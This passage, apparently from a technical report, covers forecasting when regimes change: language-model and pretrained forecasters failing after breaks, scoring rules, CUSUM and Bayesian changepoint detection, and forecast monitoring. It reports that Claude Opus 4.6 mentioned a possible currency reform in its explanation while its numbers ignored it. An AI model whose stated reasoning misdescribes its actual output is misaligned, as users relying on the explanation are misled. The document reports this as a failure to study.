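Larger size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. On the straight-line series, further training made the smaller model's forecasts about 20% worse and did not change the larger model's accuracy. At 16 days ahead, all four versions forecast the epidemics about equally well, so a short trial would not have revealed the problem.

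### A few enormous overshoots

The damage comes from the top of the forecast range. More capable models moved their 90th percentile up to follow the growth, while their 10th percentile stayed roughly where it was. To grade a single percentile, forecasters use a quantile penalty, also called the pinball loss. For a 90th-percentile forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$ it is

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ 0.1\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

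For a 90th percentile forecast, the loss per unit of error is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, because the outcome should land above the forecast only one time in ten. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 300 has a loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20, and a forecast of 3,000 has a loss of 0.1 × 2,900 = 290.

The models' 90th percentiles were usually too low. A good 90th percentile lies above the outcome 90% of the time, but the models' did so only 61% of the time in the game at the longest horizon, and 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so they were better calibrated in this sense, but they still got worse scores.

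A small example shows how both can be true. Ten epidemics each end with 100 cases. A cautious forecaster puts the 90th percentile at 90 every time, misses all ten outcomes, and gets a penalty of 9 for each, or 90 in total. A bolder forecaster puts it at 110 for eight of the epidemics, at 90 for one, and at 10,000 for the last. These forecasts cover nine of the ten outcomes, as a 90th percentile should, but their total penalty is 8 × 1 + 9 + 990 = 1,007.

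How much this matters depends on the decision. A health agency that orders supplies in proportion to the 90th percentile would order far too much if it used the bold forecast, but an agency that only wants to know whether cases will exceed the number of beds might prefer it. An agency could cap every forecast at the size of the population, which would remove the largest errors but leave many smaller overshoots.

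### How yes/no questions hide the fault

Most tests of language-model forecasters use yes/no questions. If the question is whether a value will exceed 50 and the outcome is 100, two forecasts with 90th percentiles of 300 and 3,000 can both assign a high probability to yes. Their Brier scores may be identical, even though their quantile penalties are 20 and 290.

The CRPS reflects the difference because it sums Brier scores over every possible threshold. A forecast with a 90th percentile of 3,000 gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding any threshold below that. If the outcome is 100, each threshold between 300 and 3,000 has a Brier score of at least 0.1², or 0.01. That is negligible for one question, but summed over those 2,700 units it adds at least 27 to the CRPS.

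When Merrill and colleagues scored the same game forecasts of quantities that can shrink, the correlation between capability and performance was −0.51 under the CRPS and +0.50 under a Brier score with a single threshold. For measles at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds spread across the range of actual outcomes, and the more capable models did better at all nine. Those models' worse CRPS must therefore come mostly from thresholds that outcomes rarely or never reached. A benchmark with only yes/no questions at ordinary thresholds would rank the models with the most extreme overshoots highest, so Merrill and colleagues advise adding a score that covers the whole range.

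### Knowing the subject without using the knowledge

Models given only the numbers can't use the fact that epidemics peak or that governments reform currencies. A general warning that the trend might not continue did not help with COVID-19, where the correlation was −0.60 with the warning. It helped only slightly with hyperinflation and somewhat with house prices.

The effect of naming the subject varied widely across series. For COVID-19, giving the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject removed the negative correlation for house prices, weakened it for measles, and had no effect for hyperinflation.

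The COVID-19 result may overstate the models' ability, because their training data described the pandemic. A model that can identify the country and month may partly reproduce the curve from that data, which it could not do for a break that is still under way. In a second measles test, Merrill and colleagues reduced this risk by telling the models only that the numbers described a communicable disease, without naming the disease, the state or the year. The correlation moved from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks and from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, so general knowledge about epidemics helped, but only partly.

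Merrill and colleagues asked four of the models directly what was happening to each economy at the time, and the answers correctly described the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 cases, so ignorance doesn't explain the hyperinflation failures. In the Brazilian case, which covered prices from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)" but chose to follow the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. The model rightly raised the possibility of a reform, but this had almost no effect on its numbers. A user who read only the explanation would have thought that the forecast allowed for a reform.

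Longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. Merrill and colleagues let three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, reason longer about 300 measles series. Their scores on forecasts 16 and 20 weeks ahead changed by less than 5%.

### Calibration in ordinary times

Language models are overconfident even when there is no break. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. When the models stated more than 90% confidence, 15% to 32% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model.

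Nel also reports very large calibration errors, but these are harder to trust. The models were supposed to give the probability of "yes", but some seem to have given their confidence in whichever answer they chose. GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once, although it answered "no" to most of the questions.

Pretrained forecasters learn from many unrelated time series instead of text, and users apply them to a new series without retraining. They are much better calibrated on ordinary data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on six datasets, including online reviews, heart rates and crime. It compared the share of outcomes that should have fallen below each forecast percentile, from the 10th to the 90th, with the share that did. The average gap was mostly around 5 percentage points or less, except on patent counts, where every method did badly.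 Two older methods fitted to each dataset did worse.

These datasets weren't selected for breaks, so the good results apply to normal conditions.

### Working out that the rules have changed

A pretrained forecaster's parameters stay fixed during use, but it can still adapt because it reads the recent history before each forecast. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models and many pretrained forecasters, can recognize a break from that history alone.

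The ideal method considers every date at which the break might have happened. For each candidate date $k$ it makes a forecast $m_k$ using only the data since then, and works out the probability $\alpha_k$ that $k$ is the right date. The final forecast is the weighted average

$$\hat{y} = \sum_k \alpha_k m_k.$$

A forecaster who is unsure when a break happened can average the forecasts implied by each possible date, weighted by the probability of that date. For example, if there is an 80% probability that the break came three periods ago, which implies a forecast of 20, and a 20% probability that it came earlier, which implies 15, the weighted average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 19. Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate this calculation to any desired accuracy for a single break between two linear rules, though it needs more components when there are more candidate dates.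 The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

In their experiments training did find them. The team trained small transformers on short artificial sequences in which the rule changed once, and then measured the error at each step:

- Transformers with no information about the date made errors at the break almost ten times larger than usual, and needed several more observations to recover.
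- Transformers that learned the date just after the break made one very bad forecast and then recovered at once.
- Transformers that knew the date in advance avoided the very bad forecast, although they still had to wait for data on the new rule.

The uninformed transformers also did slightly worse before the break, because their forecasts had to allow for one at any moment. All the transformers came close to the best possible performance given the information they had. But every training sequence contained exactly one break, always in the middle third. In real use, a break may or may not come, and if it does, the new regime may be unlike anything in the forecaster's training data.

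Dudley and colleagues then tested the idea on real data with TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes a table as input. They collected disease records from Thailand around changes in government policy between 1980 and 2021, and added a column giving the distance to the policy change. Every table, with or without this column, already indicated whether to expect a rise or a fall. Adding the column cut the error by about 25% for forecasts that were made shortly before the change and extended past it. The advantage faded as data from the new regime came in.

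A similar column for the US Federal Reserve's interest rate announcements improved forecasts of the federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index. The team forecast the next day's value of each series, although the paper's summary describes the task as forecasting volatility, which is how much a series fluctuates.

These gains need no retraining, so an agency could get them with little effort whenever it knows the date of a change in advance, as with a new tax or the end of a lockdown. They aren't available ahead of a surprise such as the Delta wave in the summer of 2021. Nobody could have entered its date into a table beforehand, though a forecaster who spotted the wave early could have entered it in July.

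### False data and real breaks

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on energy, electricity and weather data, first with clean input and then with four kinds of fault inserted into it. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.544. TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster from Google, ranked second on clean data and 18th on robustness. The three pretrained forecasters in the test had the largest average errors once the faults were inserted.

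One of the four faults resembles a regime change. It alters the level, trend, seasonal pattern and volatility of the latest part of the history, and deletes some of the data around the switch. This fault raised the median squared error of TimesFM by about 87,000%, which corresponds to an error about 30 times larger in the data's original units. It raised the squared error of an LSTM, an older type of neural network with middling accuracy on clean data, by only 9%.

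However, Zhao and colleagues changed only the input and left the future as it was. Their test resembles a broken sensor more than a change in the world, and the two call for different responses. Suppose a series has stayed near 10 for months and the last few readings are near 30. A forecaster that ignores the new readings will do well if the sensor is broken, because the true future is still near 10, but will be off by about 20 if the world has changed and the future is near 30.

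The results for the simplest forecast confirm this. Repeating the last value is a sensible reaction to a real location shift, but here it raised the squared error by about 27,000% because the last value was false. A model can do well on this fault by barely reacting to recent data, which would be a serious weakness after a real break. *TS-Fault* is therefore good evidence that pretrained forecasters rely heavily on their latest input, but it doesn't show that they adapt badly to a new regime. They might even adapt faster than the LSTM.

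Real emergencies can involve both problems at once. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. Demand for heating reached a record while power plants froze and sensors failed. A forecaster had to treat the surge in demand as real while discounting some of the sensor readings. The later paper's framework also allows the future values to change, so it could support a true test of regime change.

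### Time to recovery

Average accuracy over a long record says little about how quickly a model adapts. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose measuring the time to recovery, which is the number of steps after a break until the model's error is back at its earlier average:

$$\text{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_I + k) \le E_{\text{baseline}}\}.$$

Here $t_I$ is the time of the break, $E$ is the error at a given step, and $E_{\text{baseline}}$ is the model's average error in a stable period before the break. Dai and colleagues argue that such a measure would penalize models that rely only on past values and can't see the outside event that caused the break. They don't report any measurements.

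The measure tracks something users want to know, but a single lucky forecast can satisfy the definition. After average inflation moves from 2% to 6%, the inflation model's forecasts are 0.8 points too low on average. If the unpredictable part of inflation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the model's average error before the shift was about 0.4 points. After the shift, noise brings the error down to that level or lower in about 20% of quarters. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 60%, so the model would probably count as recovered within a year without having adapted at all. Requiring the average error over several periods to return to its earlier level would largely solve this.

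A noisier new regime causes the reverse problem, because even a perfect model may never get back to its old error. It would be fairer to compare the model with a simple forecast fitted to the new data. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the errors in the meantime, so two periods of very bad forecasts would count as better than three periods of slightly poor ones.

### Advice from before the break

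A chatbot that answers from memory describes the world as it was when its training data ended. The gap between that date and a user's question can be long. The training data of Claude Opus 4.5 ended in April 2025, according to Nel, who tested it on questions that closed in October and November of that year. The gap does little harm if nothing important changes during it. But suppose a chatbot's data ended in August 2021, and a British employer asked it in October 2022 what inflation to assume in a pay offer. Official forecasts from the time of its training were at least seven percentage points too low, but an answer based on them would have read as fluently as a correct one.

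A simple safeguard against this problem can make it worse. *LEAP* (2026) presents a method that starts with an estimate based on past data and updates it using a language model's estimates. The method discards any estimate more than four standard deviations from the starting one as a probable mistake. This rule is meant partly to catch outdated figures that the model remembers. It is sensible in stable times, but after a location shift it can discard correct estimates instead. If inflation averaged 2% in the past with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the rule rejects anything above 4%, so it would discard a correct estimate of 6% and keep an outdated one of 2%.

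Web search, the obvious remedy, has mixed effects on forecasts. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four language models 150 yes/no questions from 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts published before each question was written. With news, the models' average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. Across all six subjects, it fell from about 64% to 62%. With only 25 questions per subject, the individual changes are uncertain, but news clearly didn't reliably improve accuracy.

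Some of the errors came from models treating reports of a possible change as if the change had happened. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no with 85% confidence. Given headlines from April and May about likely increases, it switched to yes with 65% confidence. A chatbot with search can therefore report a break that never happens, as well as miss a real one.

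Search should help more when a user asks for the current interest rate than when the user asks where it will go, because looking up a fact is easier than forecasting. Even after finding the new rate, a chatbot may base the rest of its advice on older knowledge. For example, it might recommend a loan using rules of thumb from a decade of low rates.

Dates and stated conditions would help the employer see when the advice is out of date, though they would not make it more accurate. Given "Based on data up to August 2021, and assuming inflation stays below 4%", the employer could check both the date and the inflation rate, which was above 4% by October 2022. But a condition is useful only if it affects the recommendation. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned currency reform in its Brazilian forecast but still predicted numbers that followed the trend.

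## Detecting a break and how long detection takes

A change as large as the British inflation of 2022 is easy to see, but many breaks are not. When the average of a series moves by one standard deviation of its usual noise, each new figure still looks ordinary, and only several together show that something has changed. The designer of a detector has to choose how many figures to wait for, because waiting for more reduces false alarms but leaves people relying on a broken model for longer.

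### Tests for a finished record

The best-known tests look back over a finished record. The econometrician Gregory Chow published one in 1960 that checks whether a model's coefficients changed at a date the analyst names in advance. The analyst fits the model once to the whole record and once to each side of the date, and adds up the squared errors. With $S$ for the whole record, $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the two parts, $n$ observations and $k$ coefficients, the test statistic is

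$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}.$$

Splitting the record always reduces the squared errors a little, so a reduction is evidence of a break only if it is larger than chance usually produces.

Suppose the model is a plain average, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the average rises by 1 halfway through 40 quarters. The squared errors add up to about 38 with a separate average for each half and 48 with one average for the whole record, so $F = 10$. Without a break, $F$ would exceed 4.1 only one time in 20, so the test detects this break. If the same break comes four quarters before the end, splitting the record there reduces the squared errors by only 3.6 and $F$ is about 3.6, so the test misses the break even though the analyst named the right date.

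Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later developed a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. It searches for the division of the record that gives the smallest total squared error. Such tests need a stretch of data after a break, so they can't detect the most recent breaks. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, report that analysts usually hold back 5% to 15% of the record for this. In 25 years of quarterly data, that is between one and four years.

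Repeating such a test every quarter also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years would be 64%. Successive tests share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it keeps rising for as long as the forecaster keeps testing. Monitoring methods avoid this by setting a single false-alarm rate for the whole sequence of checks.

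### The cumulative sum method

E. S. Page proposed the most widely used monitoring method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control in factories. It adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Let $z_t$ be the latest forecast error, measured in standard deviations. The update is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

and the alarm goes off when $C_t$ passes a threshold $h$. The user usually sets $k$ to half the shift worth detecting, so $k = 0.5$ for a shift of one standard deviation. While nothing has changed, the errors average zero and the sum tends to fall by 0.5 per observation, but it can't go below zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, it rises by 0.5 per observation on average. A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, watches for downward shifts.

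A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through an artificial series with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth observation the mean is about 56.5, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the upward sum develops like this:

| Observation | Value | Error in standard deviations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
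| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at observation 12, the fifth after the shift. The highest value in the series is observation 4, which came before the shift. No value is more than three standard deviations from 50, so checking only for outliers would have missed the change.

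The sum is a much worse guide to when the change happened. Analysts often date a change to just after the last time the sum was at zero. Here that was observation 1, so the estimated date is six observations too early. Re-estimating a model from that date would mix six observations from the old regime with five from the new.

### The limit on speed

The threshold sets both the false-alarm interval $G$, the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and the detection delay. To see how they are related, it helps to measure the evidence in each observation as the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the observation is in the new regime, divided by how probable it is in the old one. The average of this after a change is $D$, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in a normal mean, the evidence in one observation is $\delta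 z - \delta^2/2$. After the change $z$ averages $\delta$, so

$$D = \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

For a shift of one standard deviation the evidence is $z - 0.5$, which is exactly what the CUSUM adds at each step.

If the accumulated evidence reaches $\ln G$, the data since some date are $G$ times as probable in the new regime as in the old. Chance alone produces a ratio that large at most once in $G$ tries, and Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the corresponding guarantee: a CUSUM with this threshold has a false-alarm interval of at least $G$. After a change the evidence grows by $D$ per observation, so reaching the threshold takes about

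$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln G}{D}.$$

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do better than this when $G$ is long, and that the CUSUM achieves it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, calls his result the first of its kind. So no algorithm can beat a well-tuned CUSUM by much if both see the same data and the two regimes are known. To detect a break much sooner, a forecaster needs data in which the two regimes differ more.

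For a shift of one standard deviation, $D$ is 0.5. With quarterly data and one false alarm in 25 years, $G$ is 100 and the delay is 4.6 / 0.5, or about 9 quarters. Making false alarms four times rarer, or one in a century, increases the delay to about 12 quarters. With daily data and one false alarm in two years, $G$ is 730 and the delay is 6.6 / 0.5, or about 13 days.

The daily figure assumes that the shift is as large relative to daily noise as to quarterly noise, which is often untrue. If a quarterly figure is the average of 63 trading days with independent noise, a shift of one standard deviation in the quarterly figure is only 0.13 standard deviations in the daily one. Each day then supplies 0.008 units of evidence, and 63 days supply 0.5, the same as the quarterly figure. With daily data, the forecaster doesn't have to wait for the quarter to end, but has no more evidence once it does.

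Some changes are far easier to detect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to the moment a language model starts making things up, and estimates $D$ at about 3.5 per token (a word or part of one). That is seven times the evidence from a shift of one standard deviation.

### How good the approximation is

The formula is a first-order approximation, and the exact figures are known. The statistics software company SAS publishes tables of them for a CUSUM that watches for shifts in one direction:

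| Shift, in standard deviations | False-alarm interval | Exact delay | $\ln(G)/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 | 13.3 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 118 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 335 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 931 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 94 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about three observations sooner than the formula gives. This is consistent with Lorden's limit, which holds as $G$ becomes very long, when three observations hardly matter. At ordinary values of $G$, the threshold $\ln G$ is higher than necessary. With $h = 5$, the guarantee is no more than one false alarm in 148 observations, but the actual interval is 931. Interpolating in the table gives a detection delay of about 6 quarters instead of 9 for the quarterly example, and about 10 days instead of 13 for the daily one.

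The formula correctly predicts how the delay grows with $G$. Both columns rise by about two observations from one row to the next. The formula is poor for small shifts. It predicts that halving a shift quadruples the delay, but at false-alarm intervals near 100 the exact delay only somewhat more than doubles.

The break is easier to detect in the inflation model whose average moved from 2% to 6%. Its one-quarter-ahead forecasts were 0.8 points too low, which is 1.6 standard deviations when the noise is 0.5 points. The formula gives a detection delay of 3.6 quarters, so a forecaster running a CUSUM on the errors could expect an alarm within a year.

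These figures assume independent errors with a known mean and standard deviation. If errors come in runs, as many economic errors do, false alarms are more frequent than in the tables. Data revisions also add to the delay. Early GDP figures for 2008 showed only a mild fall, so a detector using them would have had a weaker signal. A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of the shift has to run both sums, which halves the interval between false alarms for the same delay.

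### Large jumps, rising costs and many series

The obvious alternative to the CUSUM is an alarm whenever a single error exceeds three standard deviations. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of observations until an alarm:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
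| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The simple rule works better only for very large jumps, so engineers often run the two together. The same chapter describes a variant for a process that has just restarted after a repair. If the sum starts at half the threshold instead of zero, the delay for a shift of one standard deviation falls from 10.4 to 6.4 observations, while the false-alarm interval falls only from 465 to 430. A forecaster could use this variant when putting a re-estimated model back into service, because if the repair didn't work, the model will most likely fail right away.

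Average delay is the wrong target if each further week does more harm than the last, as in a growing epidemic. Halme and Koivunen describe a solution by the engineer Vincent Poor for harm that grows by a constant factor $\beta$ per observation, which is to add $\ln \beta$ to the sum at every step. If each week of delay does 20% more harm than the one before, that adds 0.18 per week. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum climbs by 0.68 per week instead of 0.5. It also falls more slowly before the shift, so the threshold has to be higher to keep false alarms just as rare.

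Monitoring more series produces more false alarms unless each detector is less sensitive, which slows detection. If a health agency monitors 50 states and each state's detector gives a false alarm every 100 weeks on average, the agency gets one every two weeks. To reduce that to one every 100 weeks nationwide, each detector must average 5,000 weeks between false alarms. By the formula, this raises the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 9 weeks to 17. When a break hits many states together, the agency can detect it much faster by combining their evidence. Ten states with independent noise would supply ten times as much evidence per week as one state, but state forecast errors are usually correlated, so the real gain is smaller.

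### The probability of each possible break date

A CUSUM alarm is a yes or a no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead keep a running probability for every possible time since the last change. With each new observation their method goes through four steps:

1. For each possible time since the last change, calculate how probable the new observation is, using only the data since then.
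2. Multiply this by the current probability of that time. Move a small share of the result, the assumed chance of a change at each step, to "a new regime starts now".
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
4. Forecast with each possible time, and average the forecasts using the new probabilities as weights.

The last step is the weighted average that the small transformers of Dudley and colleagues learned to approximate.

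Suppose a series has stayed around 0 for a long time with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster expects a change about once in 100 observations. After a change, the new average could fall anywhere around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. A reading of 3 is 18 times as probable in a new regime as in the old one, but the odds beforehand were 99 to 1 against a change. After that reading, the odds of a change are therefore 18 to 99, or about 15%, and the forecast moves from 0 to 0.4. A second reading of 3 would raise the probability of a change to 92% and the forecast to about 2.6, while a reading of 0 would lower the probability to about 2%.

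The forecast therefore adapts without anyone having to declare a break. The probability of a break is also useful for deciding when to switch to a fallback. If staying with a broken model does four times as much harm as switching needlessly, switching is better once that probability passes 20%, provided that waiting for more data isn't an option.

However, the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check in advance. A forecaster who expected a change every ten observations instead of every hundred would put the probability of a break at 67% rather than 15% after the first reading of 3. The answer also depends on the assumed range of new averages, and a break unlike any before may fall outside that range.

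Adams and MacKay tried the method on daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975, looking for changes in volatility. They plotted the results alongside three events: the conviction of two Watergate burglars, the start of the Arab oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. The plot illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how well it works, because they measured neither delays nor false alarms, and some notable event will lie near almost any date in three years of news.

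Halme and Koivunen compared the CUSUM with Bayesian methods in a simulation with a shift of half a standard deviation and a false-alarm interval of 1,000 for every method. The CUSUM had the shortest delay in the worst case, when the change came right at the start of monitoring. The Bayesian methods were faster when the change came later.

### What an alarm is worth

Detection helps a forecaster only if it improves later forecasts. Eklund and colleagues tested this by comparing two forecasters in simulations with a single break. The first ran a CUSUM, waited five observations after an alarm, and then shifted gradually over the next 20 to a model fitted only to data since the alarm. The second did no monitoring and always used just the last 20 observations.

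For the largest shift in the average, 2.8 standard deviations, monitoring reduced the typical error by 18% compared with ignoring the break. Always using only the last 20 observations reduced it by 42%. When there was no break, monitoring did not raise the error, while the 20-observation window raised it by 9%. Eklund and colleagues conclude that monitoring brings only small gains and prefer methods that don't depend on it.

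Their result probably understates what an alarm can do, because a shift of 2.8 standard deviations is visible within a few observations and much of the later delay came from their cautious rule for switching models. They also considered using an alarm only to trigger re-estimation, but a user can also respond to one by immediately ceasing to trust the forecast.

### Monitoring parameters, inputs or errors

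A CUSUM can monitor any series, and the choice of series matters more than the choice of algorithm. A simple equation from Rossi, illustrated with numbers below, shows why testing a model's parameters for breaks can mislead in either direction. If the outcome is $y = \beta x + \text{noise}$ and a forecaster always predicts zero, the average squared error is $\beta^2$ times the variance of $x$, plus the variance of the noise.

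| Period | $\beta$ | Variance of $x$ | Variance of noise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A parameter test would raise an alarm at the change from A to B, even though the forecasts stay as good as before, and would miss the change from B to C, where the squared error more than doubles while the parameter stays the same. The change from A to B still matters, because a forecaster who used $x$ in period B could halve the squared error. Someone who watched only the old model's errors would never find this out.

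Rossi recommends evaluating forecasts over short periods because errors in opposite directions can cancel out over a long one. Rossi tested inflation forecasts from the US Federal Reserve and from a survey of professional forecasters for bias. Tests over the whole record found no sign of bias in either, with p-values of about 0.8, because both had been too low in the 1970s and too high for long stretches afterwards. A test over shorter windows found bias in both. Rossi centred each window on the date being tested, so the windows include later data, but a forecaster can run the same kind of test on only the most recent errors.

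Monitoring inputs is fast because inputs are available before outcomes. Many monitoring tools measure how far incoming data differ from older data. A common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly how far the old values would have to move, on average, to become the new ones. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested whether this distance and two similar measures predict when two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, get worse. It used road traffic data and nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends or from rush hour to quieter times.

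The distance measures failed to predict loss of accuracy. Across the nine shifts, the correlation between the two was −0.47, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.20). The largest distances came from off-peak hours, when traffic is easier to forecast and both models improved. In San Diego, weekends had the smallest distance of the three shifts, yet Chronos-2's error rose by 29%, and a plain historical average beat both models.

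Part of the explanation is that these forecasters rescale each stretch of history by its own mean and standard deviation before forecasting, then undo the rescaling. A forecaster of this type that continues 10, 12, 14 with 16 will continue 110, 112, 114 with 116. If the real series has also moved up by 100, the distance is 100 but the forecast error is unchanged.

That argument covers only histories entirely in the new regime. Just after a break, the history contains both levels, and the rescaling can't remove the difference between them. Bishi and colleagues didn't test this, because their shifts recur every day or week and the models had up to several days of history from both conditions. A large input shift may therefore still be a warning in the first days after a real break. It justifies a closer look, but this evidence doesn't justify switching a model off because of it.

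### Errors against a baseline

Forecast errors directly measure what users care about. Comparing them with a baseline's errors helps to distinguish a bad model from a hard period. If a new wave doubles every model's errors, the model may still be the best available. However, errors can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.

A forecaster can detect a break sooner by monitoring its shortest-horizon forecasts. In the inflation model, the error of a four-quarter-ahead forecast is a weighted sum of the one-quarter-ahead errors made along the way, so waiting for it adds no information. For other models, the longer forecasts need checking too, because language models that looked equally good on epidemics at 16 days performed very differently at 210 days.

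Recording the size and sign of each error also helps detect a shift in the average sooner. Some monitors, including the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's and those of bank supervisors, count how often outcomes fall outside the stated range. After the average shifts by one standard deviation, the share of outcomes outside a 95% interval rises from 5% to 17%. By the same formula for $D$, each yes-or-no result provides about 0.1 units of evidence, compared with 0.5 for the error itself. Counting misses therefore takes several times longer to detect a shift in the average, though it can catch a rise in volatility that leaves the average error at zero.

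Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of a failure that a baseline would have exposed. From 2008, Google used search queries to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, about two weeks before the CDC could publish it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) showed that the estimates had been too high in more than 90% of weeks since August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, they were about double the CDC's figure. A baseline that projected the CDC's reports forward from a few weeks earlier would have been more accurate.

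Even a monitor that recorded only whether each estimate was too high or too low would have detected the break. Suppose the estimates should be too high half the time but start to be too high nine times in ten. Each week then supplies 0.37 units of evidence. If one false alarm in ten years is acceptable, the formula gives a detection time of 17 weeks, plus two weeks for the CDC's report to arrive. Flu errors come in runs, so a monitor that allowed for this would need longer, but even twice that time would have ended before the season in which the estimates doubled.

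A forecaster needs to monitor both its accuracy relative to a baseline and the cumulative sum (CUSUM) of its own errors, because the comparison can't detect a break when the forecaster and the baseline fail together. This happened after 2021 with the Bank of England's inflation forecasts and the baseline autoregression. Monitoring relative accuracy would not have revealed a problem with the Bank's forecasts, but a CUSUM of their errors would have kept rising.

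### News as evidence

Outside information can shorten the delay by raising the detector's initial probability of a change. Suppose a forecaster wants to be 90% sure before acting. If the initial probability is 1%, the forecaster needs 6.8 units of evidence (measured in natural log-odds), or about 14 observations for a shift of one standard deviation. If a central bank has just announced a new policy and the initial probability is 20%, the forecaster needs 3.6 units, or about 7 observations.

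Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, combined the two kinds of evidence for the US Treasury market. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the minutes of 120 Federal Reserve policy meetings from 2010 to 2024 and asked it to pick out major changes of policy. A statistical test on 14 financial and economic series then had to confirm each date. They also used statistical detectors to propose dates, and had the language model check whether the minutes around each date contained anything that could explain a break. They scored the results against a list of 26 policy changes, counting a detection as correct if it fell within 90 days of one.

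| Method | Changes found, of 26 | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best statistical detector alone | 17 | 71% |
| Minutes, with a statistical check | 20 | 87% |
| Both directions combined | 23 | 77% |

Yi and colleagues use F1, a score that balances the two columns. It was 0.68 for the statistical detector and 0.82 for each of the others. Adding dates from the data to those from the minutes found three more changes but also produced more false alarms.

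The study shows that documents help to date policy changes, but it provides much less evidence about how quickly a forecaster could have detected them. The statistical check uses 90 days of data after each proposed date, so it can confirm a change only about three months later. Yi and colleagues report that the minutes typically dated a change to the exact day, but the Federal Reserve publishes its minutes three weeks after a meeting. A language model from 2026 was also probably trained on text about what happened between 2010 and 2024, which no model could have been at the time.

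The checks were also lenient. The statistical test confirmed every date that the language model proposed, and the model was instructed to be permissive in the reverse check. The list of 26 changes consists largely of Federal Reserve announcements, which favours a method that uses Federal Reserve documents. Another language model drafted the list, and the team then verified it against official sources.

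Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on announcements can't detect a break that nobody announces. Using the minutes alone missed the March 2023 rate rise that followed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which one of the statistical detectors picked up. A new virus variant or a bank run may be well under way before any official document mentions it. A forecaster who assumes nothing has changed because official documents don't mention a change will be slower to detect such breaks than one who never reads those documents.

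News can also cause false alarms, as when a language model read reports of possible tariff increases and wrongly forecast that they would happen. Suppose a system raises its probability of a break to 20% after every alarming headline, but only 2% of such headlines precede a break. If later data raise the system's estimate to 90%, the true probability is about 42%.

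## Warning users: wider intervals, shorter horizons and withdrawn forecasts

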